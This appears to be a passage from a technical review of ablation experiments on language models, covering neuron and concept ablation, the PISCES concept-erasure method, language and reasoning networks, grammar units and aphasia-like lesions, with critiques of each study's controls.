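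They attribute the surviving facts to cumulativity, meaning that knowledge of a relation is spread over many neurons, different facts depend on them to different degrees, and more facts fail as more neurons are removed. To check this, they took the facts that the 7B model got right after losing 1,000 neurons but wrong after losing 3,000. If each of these facts depended on particular neurons among the extra 2,000, zeroing only those 2,000 should have broken it. Summed over the 12 relations, this broke 25 of 103 facts. The other 78 failed only when the first 1,000 neurons were zeroed too. Two relations, people's mothers and players' positions in a sport, account for 16 of the 25.

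The same team then used the method on 11 concepts, including people, presidents, superheroes, stars and Pokémon. They chose neurons using unfinished sentences such as "Lincoln has a", to separate each concept from any particular relation. They zeroed the top 3,000 neurons for each concept and tested the model on 100 questions about members of that concept. Accuracy dropped sharply for Pokémon, superheroes and stars. In the 13B model, it hardly changed for people and rose for presidents.

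Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects. The first is again cumulativity. The 3,000 neurons may be too small a share of those that hold knowledge about people, in which case a larger ablation should produce the expected drop in accuracy. The second is that the neurons hold knowledge about the concept, but not the knowledge that the questions test. For example, all the questions about presidents ask for dates. Neurons that carry other information about presidents could even interfere with the answers, which would explain why accuracy rose without them.

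A third possible explanation is that the model doesn't need these neurons at all, since the ranking measures only their response to presidents. Ablating more neurons would test the first explanation, and asking about presidents' parties or home states would test the second. If neither test produced a drop, the third is probably correct.

The broad concept of a person survived damage that the narrow concept of a Pokémon did not, but this does not show that narrow concepts fail before broad ones, because the questions test fine knowledge in both cases. The questions about people require facts about individuals, such as who Tom Hanks's father is, and do not test whether the model still treats Tom Hanks as a person. The concepts also differ in how hard their questions are and how often they occur in text.

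The experiment on relations shows how far the damage spreads. The neuron sets for mothers and fathers share 2,053 of their 3,000 members, partly because the two relations involve many of the same people, and zeroing the set for fathers lowered accuracy on mothers. Zeroing the neurons for which sport someone plays harmed answers about playing positions, but not the other way round. Two effects were less predictable: zeroing the neurons for constellations harmed answers about the continents of landmarks, and in the 7B model accuracy on mothers improved after ablations for five of the other 11 relations.

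### Separating two senses of one word

Words with two meanings allow a tighter comparison, because the word stays the same while the concept changes. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine. If a researcher uses sentences about the bird to identify bird neurons, some of those neurons may respond just as strongly to sentences about the machine.

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how common this problem is, using 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs from sentences in which people had labelled each word's sense. In nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neuron activity was more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. The gap narrowed in later layers but did not close. This fits Niu and colleagues' objection, since neurons that seem to respond to a concept often respond to a word instead.

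The next step was to sort neurons by how well they distinguish two senses of a word. Each neuron's score is the size of its contrast between the two senses, divided by the standard deviation. Neurons scoring above 2 count as sense-selective, and reasonably active neurons scoring below 0.5 count as sense-blind. In the 12-layer models, fewer than 1% of neurons in any layer were sense-selective.

They then applied mean ablation to GPT-2, for 53 words and 142 neurons per group, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting a text.

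| Neurons ablated | Change on sentences with sense A | Change on sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The first two rows form the crossed pattern of a double dissociation. However, the random ablation changed the result for sense A by 0.64, more than the 0.55 change from ablating the neurons chosen for that sense. The evidence is therefore good for sense B and weak for sense A.

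Ait Hou and Hwa calculate that ablating sense-selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones, where specificity is the gap between the two changes in the same row. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 5 when the comparison is with random neurons, and about 2 for sense A alone.

In a separate measure, GPT-2 assigned higher probability to words that fit the right sense 73% of the time. Ablating the selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for sense-blind neurons. So the selective neurons help the model tell the senses apart, but most of this ability survives without them. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating them changed next-token predictions three to five times as much as ablating a matched group, but this ratio fell to 1.2 to 2.1 in models of 12 to 13 billion parameters.

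Switching from neurons to the features of a sparse autoencoder doesn't solve the problem of word form. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, between 18% and 36% of the features active on an ambiguous word didn't distinguish between the word's senses, and in GPT-2 an autoencoder with four times as many features did no better. One feature responded equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance".

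### One unit, several concepts

If a unit serves several concepts, ablating it to remove one should harm the others. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) propose ablating the unit only when its activation falls in the range typical of the target concept. Their units are the numbers in a layer's output vector, not the neurons inside an MLP. Their concepts are the labels in text-classification tasks, such as the topic of a news story or the emotion in a message.

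For most units, the activations for each label followed a bell-shaped curve, and the curves for different labels often had different centres. Suppose a unit's activation is usually near 2 on sports stories and near 5 on business stories. Zeroing the unit on every text removes its contribution to both topics, but zeroing it only when its activation is near 2 removes its contribution to sports and mostly spares business. The team zeroed activations within 2.5 standard deviations of the target label's average. Some units don't allow this separation. The team examined two GPT-2 units closely and found that the ranges for four news topics were partly distinct in one unit and overlapped completely in the other.

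They compared the two kinds of ablation near the end of each model. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on the target label and on the other labels. DBPedia is a task of sorting encyclopedia articles into 14 categories.

| Model and task | Target, whole unit | Others, whole unit | Target, range only | Others, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
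| GPT-2, DBPedia | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBPedia | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

Restricting the ablation to a range reduced the harm to other labels in all four cases, with nearly the same effect on the target. In GPT-2, which the team had fine-tuned on each task, the ablation was very selective on DBPedia. In Llama-3.2-3B, which had no such training, the harm to other labels remained severe. BERT lost only 1.5 to 2.8 points on the target in DBPedia, too small an effect to show much selectivity. The range method also had failures, such as on news topics in GPT-2, where the average probability of the right answer for the other labels fell by 22 points with ranges and 16 without them.

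These ablations are very large, covering 50% of the units in GPT-2 and BERT and 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. Part of the improvement also follows from the method's design. Activations are more likely to fall in the sports range on a sports story, so the method zeroes more units on sports stories than on others and damages the other topics less. The results show that activations differ between labels, but not that later layers treat each range as a separate signal. A useful control would zero as many units on each text as the method does, but choose them at random, and compare the damage.

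### Erasing a concept from the weights

Another way to deal with shared neurons is to edit what each one adds to the residual stream. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PISCES. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector of output weights to the stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. PISCES removes the part of that vector that carries the concept and keeps the rest.

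It works in four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, already trained on the MLP's outputs, provides a stock of features. The method looks up which words each feature makes more or less likely, and selects those whose words mostly belong to the concept, such as "Hogwarts" for Harry Potter. A person then checks the selection.
2. The autoencoder rewrites every neuron's output vector as a sum of features.
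3. Where a selected feature is strong enough in a vector, the method changes its strength to a negative value.
4. It converts the edited sum back into a vector, which permanently replaces the original weights.

Editing only the vectors with a strong concept feature matters because each conversion introduces a small error, and many small errors add up.

The team erased 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, guns, golf, baseball, uranium and the Republic of Ireland, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each concept with 50 open-ended questions. They also asked about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter, and used MMLU, an exam covering many fields. Finally, they retrained each edited model on text about the erased concept, excluding any text that contained answers to the test questions, and measured how much knowledge came back. RMU and ELM are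 alternative methods that train the model to lose a concept without first selecting features for it. All figures are percentages of the intact model's score.

| Model and method | Target concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Target after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
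| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |

PISCES erased most of the target and kept nearly all general knowledge in both models. But in Llama 3.1 8B, RMU was almost as effective and selective as PISCES before retraining, with differences well inside the margins of error. Since RMU doesn't involve locating the concept, a selective edit is not by itself evidence that the concept was located where the edit was made.

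The methods differ more clearly after retraining, which restored almost all of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed but only part of what PISCES had removed. These results come from the preprint by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which gives the greatest advantage as 38%. They revised this to 41% in the abstract of the published version. Even after PISCES, retraining restored more than half of the original accuracy, which complicates any claim that the concept is gone.

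The results also depended on whether the autoencoder had a feature at the right level of detail, because a tool that only has a feature for a coarse category can't cleanly remove a fine one within it. In Gemma 2 2B, erasure was more complete for concepts with closely matching features (the correlation between closeness of match and remaining accuracy was −0.72 across 11 concepts). For baseball, a feature for sport in general counted as a mismatch. PISCES worked best on golf, baseball and Ireland, which had precise features, and less well on uranium, which did not.

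### What selectivity depends on

We can't tell which type of unit is most selective by comparing figures across studies, because the studies use different models, tests and amounts of damage. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, and in these the finer units were more selective. Ablating only a range of a unit's activations spared other labels better than ablating the whole unit, and sense-selective neurons separated meanings better than sense-blind ones. Li and Subramani likewise found that circuits of neurons were far more task-specific than circuits of heads and whole MLPs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not run the matching comparison between features and whole neurons, so we can't tell how much of the selectivity in their results comes from using features. No single size of unit is always best, because some facts about a relation fail only when thousands of neurons are ablated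 together.

The evidence on popularity is mixed. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* reports its clearest effects for popular entities, but all 200 of its entities are popular, and several of the most famous failed its check. Liu and colleagues looked at how often facts occur in Dolma, an open text collection they used in place of Llama 2's unpublished training data. After they ablated a relation's neurons, the facts the model still recalled were generally more frequent than those it failed to recall. The difference was statistically significant in the 13B model (p = 0.03) but not in the 7B model (p = 0.11).

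These findings are compatible. A model may develop a dedicated neuron only for an entity that appears often in its training data, which would make popular concepts easier to remove by ablating that neuron. It may also learn frequent facts in several redundant ways, which would make the same concepts harder to remove by ablating any other set of neurons. Separating the two effects would require ablating famous and obscure entities by the same method, and testing only with questions that the intact model answers equally well for both groups.

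How selective an ablation appears depends most clearly on which other knowledge is tested. After PISCES, Gemma 2 2B lost 2.8% of its score on general knowledge (MMLU) and 15.9% on subjects similar to the target. Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.6% and 12.4%. The Llama edit therefore appears about 150 times as harmful to the target as to other knowledge when MMLU is the control, but only about seven times as harmful when similar subjects are the control. Other related concepts are also hard to separate. Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, and an ablation aimed at knowledge of fathers also damaged knowledge of mothers.

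Trump is a fairly demanding control for Obama, because both are American presidents and many questions apply to both. Most of the other controls are less closely related to their targets. If an ablation removed a model's knowledge of canaries but spared its knowledge of the capital of France, we would still know little about whether the model represents canaries separately from robins. These studies have not tested whether removing one member of a category spares the members most similar to it and the category itself.

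## Do broad abilities separate more cleanly than single concepts?

Grammar, arithmetic and working out what other people believe differ from one another far more than canaries differ from robins, so if ablation can separate anything in a language model, it should separate abilities like these. In the best evidence that it can, ablating the neurons for one task in six large models lowered scores about ten times as much on related tasks as on unrelated ones. Earlier results from smaller models were much less clear.

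The idea comes from brain research. Scans suggest that one network of brain areas responds to language, another to demanding problems such as arithmetic, and a third to other people's beliefs. Some patients with damage confined to the language areas lose much of their language but can still do arithmetic. Neuroscientists still dispute how separate the language network is.

### A language network in language models

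*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied the neuroscientists' localizer to language models almost unchanged. The researchers gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. They counted each number in the stream at each layer as one unit, so Llama-3-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. They ranked the units by a t-statistic, which divides the difference between a unit's average values for the two kinds of text by the uncertainty in that difference, and took the top 1% as the model's language network.

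Ablating this 1% made the models' output incoherent. The intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". After the ablation, Mistral 7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" and Llama 3.1 8B produced "of An O of An O of". Ablating the same number of random units did not change the sentence in four of the five models shown, and the fifth replaced "dog" with "lamb". Across ten models, ablating 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three sets of language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

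The units also responded somewhat as the brain's language areas do. Their activations were strongest for ordinary sentences, weaker for scrambled or nonsense ones, and weak for equations and computer code. They were better than random units at predicting brain scans of people reading, but only when the team used small sets of units.

These results show that the models need the units, but they don't show that the units serve only language. A model that writes "of An O of An O of" can't answer a maths question either, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the ablation leaves a model unable to do any task posed in words. The case for a separate language network in humans rests on patients who can still do arithmetic after losing language, and this experiment has no equivalent result.

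The same approach gave weaker results for reasoning. To find units for demanding problems, the team contrasted hard sums, such as 151 + 192, with easy ones, such as 7 + 15. Ablating the top 1% of these units should have hurt performance more on harder maths questions, but only three of ten models clearly showed this. For social inference, the team contrasted stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map, and found specialised units in four of ten models. The team notes that it tested no model above 13 billion parameters and used only one benchmark for each of these abilities. The social contrast also used only ten stories of each kind, which may be too few to pick units reliably.

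### The outlier objection

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer another explanation for the wrecked output. Some units in a transformer are outliers, with activations up to 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer. Even storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. If the localizer picked out such units, zeroing them would badly damage the output whether or not they were involved in language.

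The t-statistic partly protects against this. Suppose an ordinary unit averages 1.0 on sentences and 0.9 on made-up words, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while an outlier averages 100 and 90, with a standard deviation of 10. Each unit's averages differ by one standard deviation, so both units get the same t-statistic despite the outlier's size. The outlier can still be selected, though. Zeroing the ordinary unit on a sentence changes its value by about 1, while zeroing the outlier changes its value by about 100, even though the outlier's averages for the two kinds of text differ by only 10.

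The random control is inconclusive because outliers are rare. If a model has ten of them, a random 1% of its units will miss all ten about 90% of the time, so random ablations would usually look harmless even though zeroing the outliers would be disastrous. A better control would use random units with activations similar in size to those of the chosen units. Replacing activations with their means instead of zero would also help, since an outlier would stay close to its usual value.

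### Circuits for formal and functional tasks

Hanna and colleagues also object that damage after an ablation shows only that the ablated set contains some of the necessary units, and may not contain them all. They looked instead for circuits that could perform a task by themselves.

They compared five formal tasks with five functional tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Formal tasks test whether a model gets the form of language right. Examples include matching verbs to subjects, forming the plural of a made-up noun, and completing "Roses are a type of" with "flower". Functional tasks use language for some other purpose, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which box contains an apple.

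For each task, they ranked the connections between attention heads and MLPs, and added them in order until the circuit recovered 85% of the model's performance. All other connections carried values from an alternative text. They measured recovery as

*faithfulness = (circuit's score − fully replaced score) ÷ (intact score − fully replaced score)*

where "fully replaced" means that every connection carries values from the alternative text.

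If the models had a single language network, circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and very little with functional ones. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional task. These small differences give little support to a single network. Every circuit included every MLP, but excluding the connections common to all circuits only reduced the median overlap from 0.11 to 0.10.

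The team added two tasks with no sentences in them, sums written in symbols and repeating a random token, to test whether functional circuits overlap with formal ones because the model has to read the question. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average, close to the figure for functional tasks posed in words.

Another test gave more support for a division between formal and functional tasks. The team ran each task's circuit on the other tasks and measured its faithfulness. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when the circuit came from one group and the task from the other. When the team clustered tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks formed their own cluster. The grouping was even clearer with circuits made of whole components or of single numbers in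 the components' outputs.

The two groups therefore differ, but the similarity within each is slight. A circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another, far less than it should if the tasks shared a language network.

### Four domains in six large models

Han and colleagues tested more tasks in larger models. Their 46 tasks include eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. A physical question might be whether an iron chain sinks or floats, and a social question might be how Ali feels after losing a competition. The six models, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, have 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to select 0.1% of a model's neurons, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending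 on the model.

Pairs of tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for pairs in different domains. A clustering method that was not given the domain labels largely recovered the domains from these overlaps, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

When the team ablated one task's neurons and tested the model on the others, accuracy fell by 25.9 points on tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The drop within a domain was at least six times the drop outside it in every model. The table gives the average drops in points.

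| Domain | Its neurons ablated, tested on its other tasks | Its neurons ablated, tested on other domains | Other domains' neurons ablated, tested on its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The evidence is good for three of the four domains. For social reasoning, the difference between related and unrelated tasks was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.07 and 0.15). Ablating neurons from other domains harmed social tasks about half as much as ablating neurons chosen for other social tasks did.

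Although the four domains had separate neurons, these were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. Only language also had a substantial number in the early layers. Ablating whole layers would therefore have removed neurons from several domains at once.

The drops outside a domain are small partly because of the counterfactual ablation. Suppose a model is working out 132 − 129, and the alternative text is 130 − 129. The ablation gives the language neurons the values they would have on the alternative text. Both texts have the same form, so a neuron that helps the model read arithmetic problems may have nearly the same value on each. Swapping the values would then have almost no effect, even if the model depended completely on that neuron.

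Mean and zero ablation avoid this limitation because they remove everything the neuron conveys about the text. The team repeated the experiment with both methods on Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the drop on other tasks in the same domain, then on tasks in other domains.

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
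| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The separation therefore does not depend on the counterfactual method. But mean ablation of neurons chosen for one physical task lowered performance on other physical tasks by only 1.8 points. Although these neurons carry information that influences the answer, the model can still reason about the physical world nearly as well without them.

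A larger ablation has more visible effects. The team zeroed the top 5% of neurons for a domain in the same model, then asked it how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without its language neurons, the model made grammatical errors but drew the right physical conclusions. Without its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatically but wrongly concluded that the heated band would return more closely to its original length. This looks like a double dissociation, though it is based on only one question.

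The separation might also come from the tasks rather than the models, since tasks in one domain share vocabulary and often a format. To check this, the team chose neurons the same way in GPT-2 small, but did not ablate them. GPT-2 got both versions of a question right 77% of the time on language, but only 3 to 9% of the time on reasoning, where guessing would give 25%. It scored below chance because it tended to prefer the same answer to both versions. The chosen neurons overlapped 2.7 times as much within domains as across them. Without the language tasks, the ratio was only 1.6, which was of borderline statistical significance. The division between kinds of reasoning was therefore clear only in models that could do the reasoning. But GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than most of the other models, so ability may not be the relevant difference.

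Comparing the wording of the tasks is a more direct check. When the team clustered tasks by how similar their prompts were in meaning, the best measure scored 0.39 for recovering the four domains, half the score for clustering by neurons. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than this similarity predicted. But the link between domain and neuron overlap was much weaker after adjusting for this measure (0.14) than after adjusting for the other three (0.38 to 0.47), so similar meanings probably explain some of the pattern.

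### How much of the outlier objection remains

The objection mostly does not apply to the neurons that Han and colleagues studied. Attribution patching gives a score of zero to a neuron with the same huge activation on both versions of a question, and counterfactual ablation keeps an outlier at one of its natural values. The most convincing evidence comes from zero ablation, which should do the most harm to an outlier but lowered scores in other domains by only 0.6 to 0.7 points. If the chosen neurons had included outliers that the whole model depends on, those scores would have collapsed too.

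This doesn't restore the evidence for the original language network, because the two experiments differ too much. AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated numbers in the residual stream, whereas Han and colleagues ablated neurons inside MLPs, and the two groups used different models and chose units differently. A direct test would be to repeat AlKhamissi and colleagues' experiment with mean ablation and with random units matched for activation size.

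The results also seem to conflict with the circuit study, which found little overlap between formal tasks. The size of the sets may explain part of the conflict. In the six large models, overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. Hanna and colleagues' circuits of whole components took up about a quarter of the model, so a small specialised core would be hard to see in their overlaps. But their circuits of connections used only about 1 to 3% of the model and still overlapped little more within groups than across them, so size can't be the whole explanation. The choice of formal tasks probably matters too, as experiments on grammar suggest.

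### Is grammar one ability?

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* covers the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. It tests seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and ranks numbers in the residual stream by how much their values differ between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, again using a t-statistic.

The choice of units was stable. When the team split the sentence pairs for one phenomenon into halves and chose the top 1% of units from each, between 63% and 95% of the units matched. As a control, they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". Only 1.03% of the units then matched, about what chance would give. If the t-statistic selected outliers just for their size, the two halves should still have agreed, so this is good evidence that it does not.

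Zeroing the top 1% of units lowered accuracy on new pairs by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 for random units. Mean ablation also did more harm than the random control. The drop from zeroing varied widely between models, from 20.91 points in Gemma-3-4B to 0.76 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B, where the effects were inconsistent.

The 67 grammatical phenomena did not share one set of units. No unit was in the top 1% for all of them, although one in Gemma was in the top 1% for 52. The main exception was agreement, in which one word's form depends on another's, as in "these dogs", "the dogs bark" and "the girl hurt herself". Each type of agreement shared 15 to 23% of its units with the other types, but only 6 to 8% with the rest of grammar. Phenomena within categories such as quantifiers and irregular forms had almost no units in common.

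Even the agreement units may not be purely grammatical. The team also selected units that responded when one noun or verb was swapped for another, changing a sentence's meaning but keeping it grammatical. These units had a 13% overlap with the agreement sets, more than the units for other kinds of grammar had. The team interprets the 13% as evidence that agreement units mainly track grammar, because the units for different types of agreement overlap more with each other, but the difference is small.

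Agreement units were also partly shared between languages. In Gemma, Russian and English shared about 10% of their agreement units, and Chinese and English about 2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement. These results all concern which units respond to agreement, and the study did not test whether ablating the units for one type of agreement harms another.

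The experiments on four domains help fill this gap, but the study of agreement suggests a narrower reading of them. Five of the eight language tasks used by Han and colleagues test agreement, and a sixth asks for the singular or plural of a made-up noun. The damage to other language tasks when language neurons were ablated may therefore show that agreement tasks rely on shared neurons, rather than that language tasks in general do. Only two of the formal tasks that Hanna and colleagues used test agreement in this sense, which may be one reason they found less overlap.

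Across grammar as a whole, the units chosen for a phenomenon became less distinctive as the ablation grew. The table shows average accuracy drops in points.

| Units ablated | Units chosen for the phenomenon | Random units | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 5.5 | 4.37 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 4.5 | 5.93 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 1.2 | 2.45 |

The outlier problem may contribute to the large random effect at 5%, because larger random sets are more likely to include an outlier. If a model has ten outliers, the chance of including at least one is about 10% for a random 1% of units and about 40% for a random 5%. Whatever the cause, an experiment that ablated only 5% of units would have missed most of the evidence for specialised units that is clear at 0.5%.

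### From abilities to concepts

Abilities separate more consistently across models than single concepts do. Han and colleagues found separate abilities in all six of their models, whereas entity cells gave strong results in only one family of models. But even if abilities separate cleanly, concepts may not, because most concepts are used in several abilities. A model can use information about canaries to choose between "canary" and "canaries", to predict whether a cage will tip over, or to guess how a child feels when her pet dies. If each ability has its own neurons, the information about canaries might be spread across all of them, or it might be in other neurons that every ability uses.

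The method for finding ability neurons also tends to miss neurons for single concepts. Han and colleagues add up each neuron's attribution over all the examples of a task, usually about 1,000. With 1,000 examples, a neuron that contributes 0.05 to each one gets a total of 50. A neuron that contributes 0.8 to only the two examples that mention canaries gets 1.6 and has little chance of reaching the top 0.1%. The method therefore favours neurons for what the examples have in common, such as comparing weights or matching a verb to its subject, over neurons for what a single example is about.

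The choice of controls also makes abilities look easier to separate. Arithmetic and emotions are very different topics, while the hard test for a concept is separating it from its closest neighbour. The same experiments show poor separation within a domain. Neurons chosen for one task lowered accuracy on neighbouring tasks by 25.9 points on average, which is why the domains stand out clearly. If concepts were organised in the same way, ablating the units for canaries would badly damage knowledge of robins and leave knowledge of hammers almost intact, so the ablation would have located birds in general rather than canaries.

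## Do damaged language models fail as people with aphasia do?

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and drop many function words and word endings, but understand others relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little, use wrong words and sounds, and understand others poorly. (Semantic dementia is a separate condition.)

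Most of the ablations described so far were scored by counting right and wrong answers. Aphasia research also looks at which kinds of error occur together. If damage to a language model produced the same combinations, researchers could use a human disorder to decide what to look for in the model, and perhaps where to look. Three studies from 2026 and a picture-naming study of damaged LLaVA models report human-like patterns, but Roll and colleagues disagree. Much of the disagreement stems from how each team chose its lesions.

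### Lesions chosen for aphasia

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, looked for units linked to each type of aphasia in two models. One, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks eight of them for every token. The other, OLMo, is a dense model, with one MLP per layer.

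The team trained one copy of each model on 313 speech samples from people with Broca's aphasia, and another on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's. During training, they scored each unit (an expert in OLMoE, a group of neurons in OLMo) by multiplying each of its weights by that weight's gradient and adding up the sizes of the products. They then took the 0.5% to 2% of units with the highest scores and, in the original model, zeroed their outputs or overwrote their weights with random numbers.

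They scored the damaged models on the text-based parts of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test with a maximum of 100, on which a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The intact models scored between 94.0 and 94.8, so losing about a point was enough to count as aphasia. Larger lesions lowered the score further, and targeted lesions did more harm than random ones of the same size.

This is reasonable evidence that the method finds important units, but not that it finds two syndromes. Lost fluency and lost comprehension can lower a total score by the same amount. In OLMo, the curves for Broca and Wernicke lesions converged as the lesions grew. In OLMoE, Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster, but this is a difference in the amount of impairment, not its type.

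Wang and colleagues base their comparison of error types on answers to a single prompt, "How are you today?" OLMoE with a Broca lesion replied "Yes", and OLMo with a Wernicke lesion replied "You are not an AI model." A classifier assigned 80 to 95% of outputs to the intended type of aphasia, but those outputs came from the copies trained on patients' speech, not from the lesioned models. A useful control would rank units using copies trained on healthy speakers' transcripts. If destroying the top-ranked units did the same harm, the units found originally would be units for speech in general.

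*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and makes an aphasic-sounding answer the goal of the search. The model has to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, which are also standard tasks for patients. A classifier then estimates how likely the answer is to be healthy speech, one of several types of aphasia, or a "model scramble", meaning garbled output of a kind that no patient produces. The search, called CLAMP, has three steps:

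1. Zero each attention head on its own, and rank the heads by how probable the target type becomes.
2. Zero the top head, then the top two, and so on, until the target's probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Restore every head that the lesion can do without while staying above 0.5.

The search targeted Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or aphasia of any type, which made 66 settings across 11 models and two tasks. It found a suitable lesion in 54 of them: all 22 for aphasia of any type, 15 for Broca's and 17 for Wernicke's. The other 12 settings produced scrambled text. After losing 101 of its 1,600 heads, Llama-2-13B-chat's version of Cinderella was "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me," though its output still included a claim to know the story. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the lesioned models' answers, but some of these answers are weak evidence of a disorder, such as "You have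 to ask for it!", which counted as Broca's aphasia.

The 54 successes show that such lesions exist, but not that the models are organised along the lines of human aphasia, because the search kept each set of heads for producing an aphasic-sounding answer. Lesions not selected this way rarely had the same effect. The study also zeroed the most influential 1% of weights in one matrix at a time. Of these 2,272 lesions, 40 made the answer sound aphasic in any way, three produced the Broca type and none produced the Wernicke type. A search through combinations of the same lesions, guided by the classifier, reached the target in 25 of 42 settings.

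### What else the CLAMP lesions damaged

The CLAMP lesions broadly damaged general ability. The team tested the lesioned models on new prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery (TAB), which adapts clinical questions for systems that handle only text, and on two MMLU subjects, global facts and world history. The table gives medians over the successful lesions. Its last column shows how much of the right answer's original probability remained, as a share calculated from the reported drop in log-probability.

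| Model family | Aphasia symptoms per answer (of 19), intact → lesioned | Short answers right after lesion (of 15) | Probability of right MMLU answer, share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.8 → 2.6 | 8 | 79% |
| Llama-2-chat | 0.0 → 1.8 | 3 | 20% |
| Pythia | 0.0 → 2.0 | 4 | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.2 → 4.8 | 4.5 | 33% |
| All | 0.0 → 2.7 | 4 | 41% |

The short answers test comprehension and repetition, and the same models got a median of 8.5 right when intact. Qwen3.5 scored highest before the lesions, with 13 or 14 right. The loss of comprehension is a particular problem for comparing the Broca lesions with Broca's aphasia, since people with that condition keep most of their comprehension. Pythia-1B had two successful Broca lesions, one for each task, and answered none of the 15 items correctly after either.

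The Broca and Wernicke lesions also produced the intended type of aphasia in only one of 184 answers to prompts other than the Cinderella one used in the search. In people, Broca's aphasia is not limited to one topic.

The two types also did not depend on separate heads. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and over all pairs they shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. Removing a head that made the answer more Broca-like usually made it more Wernicke-like too, which is the opposite of a double dissociation.

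The aphasic-sounding answer also depended on most of the individual heads in a typical lesion, and disappeared when any one of them was restored. But the classifier labelled 80% of the new answers as scrambles and only 13% as healthy speech. Because undoing part of the damage usually produced a machine failure rather than healthy speech, the impairment doesn't look like the loss of one distinct ability.

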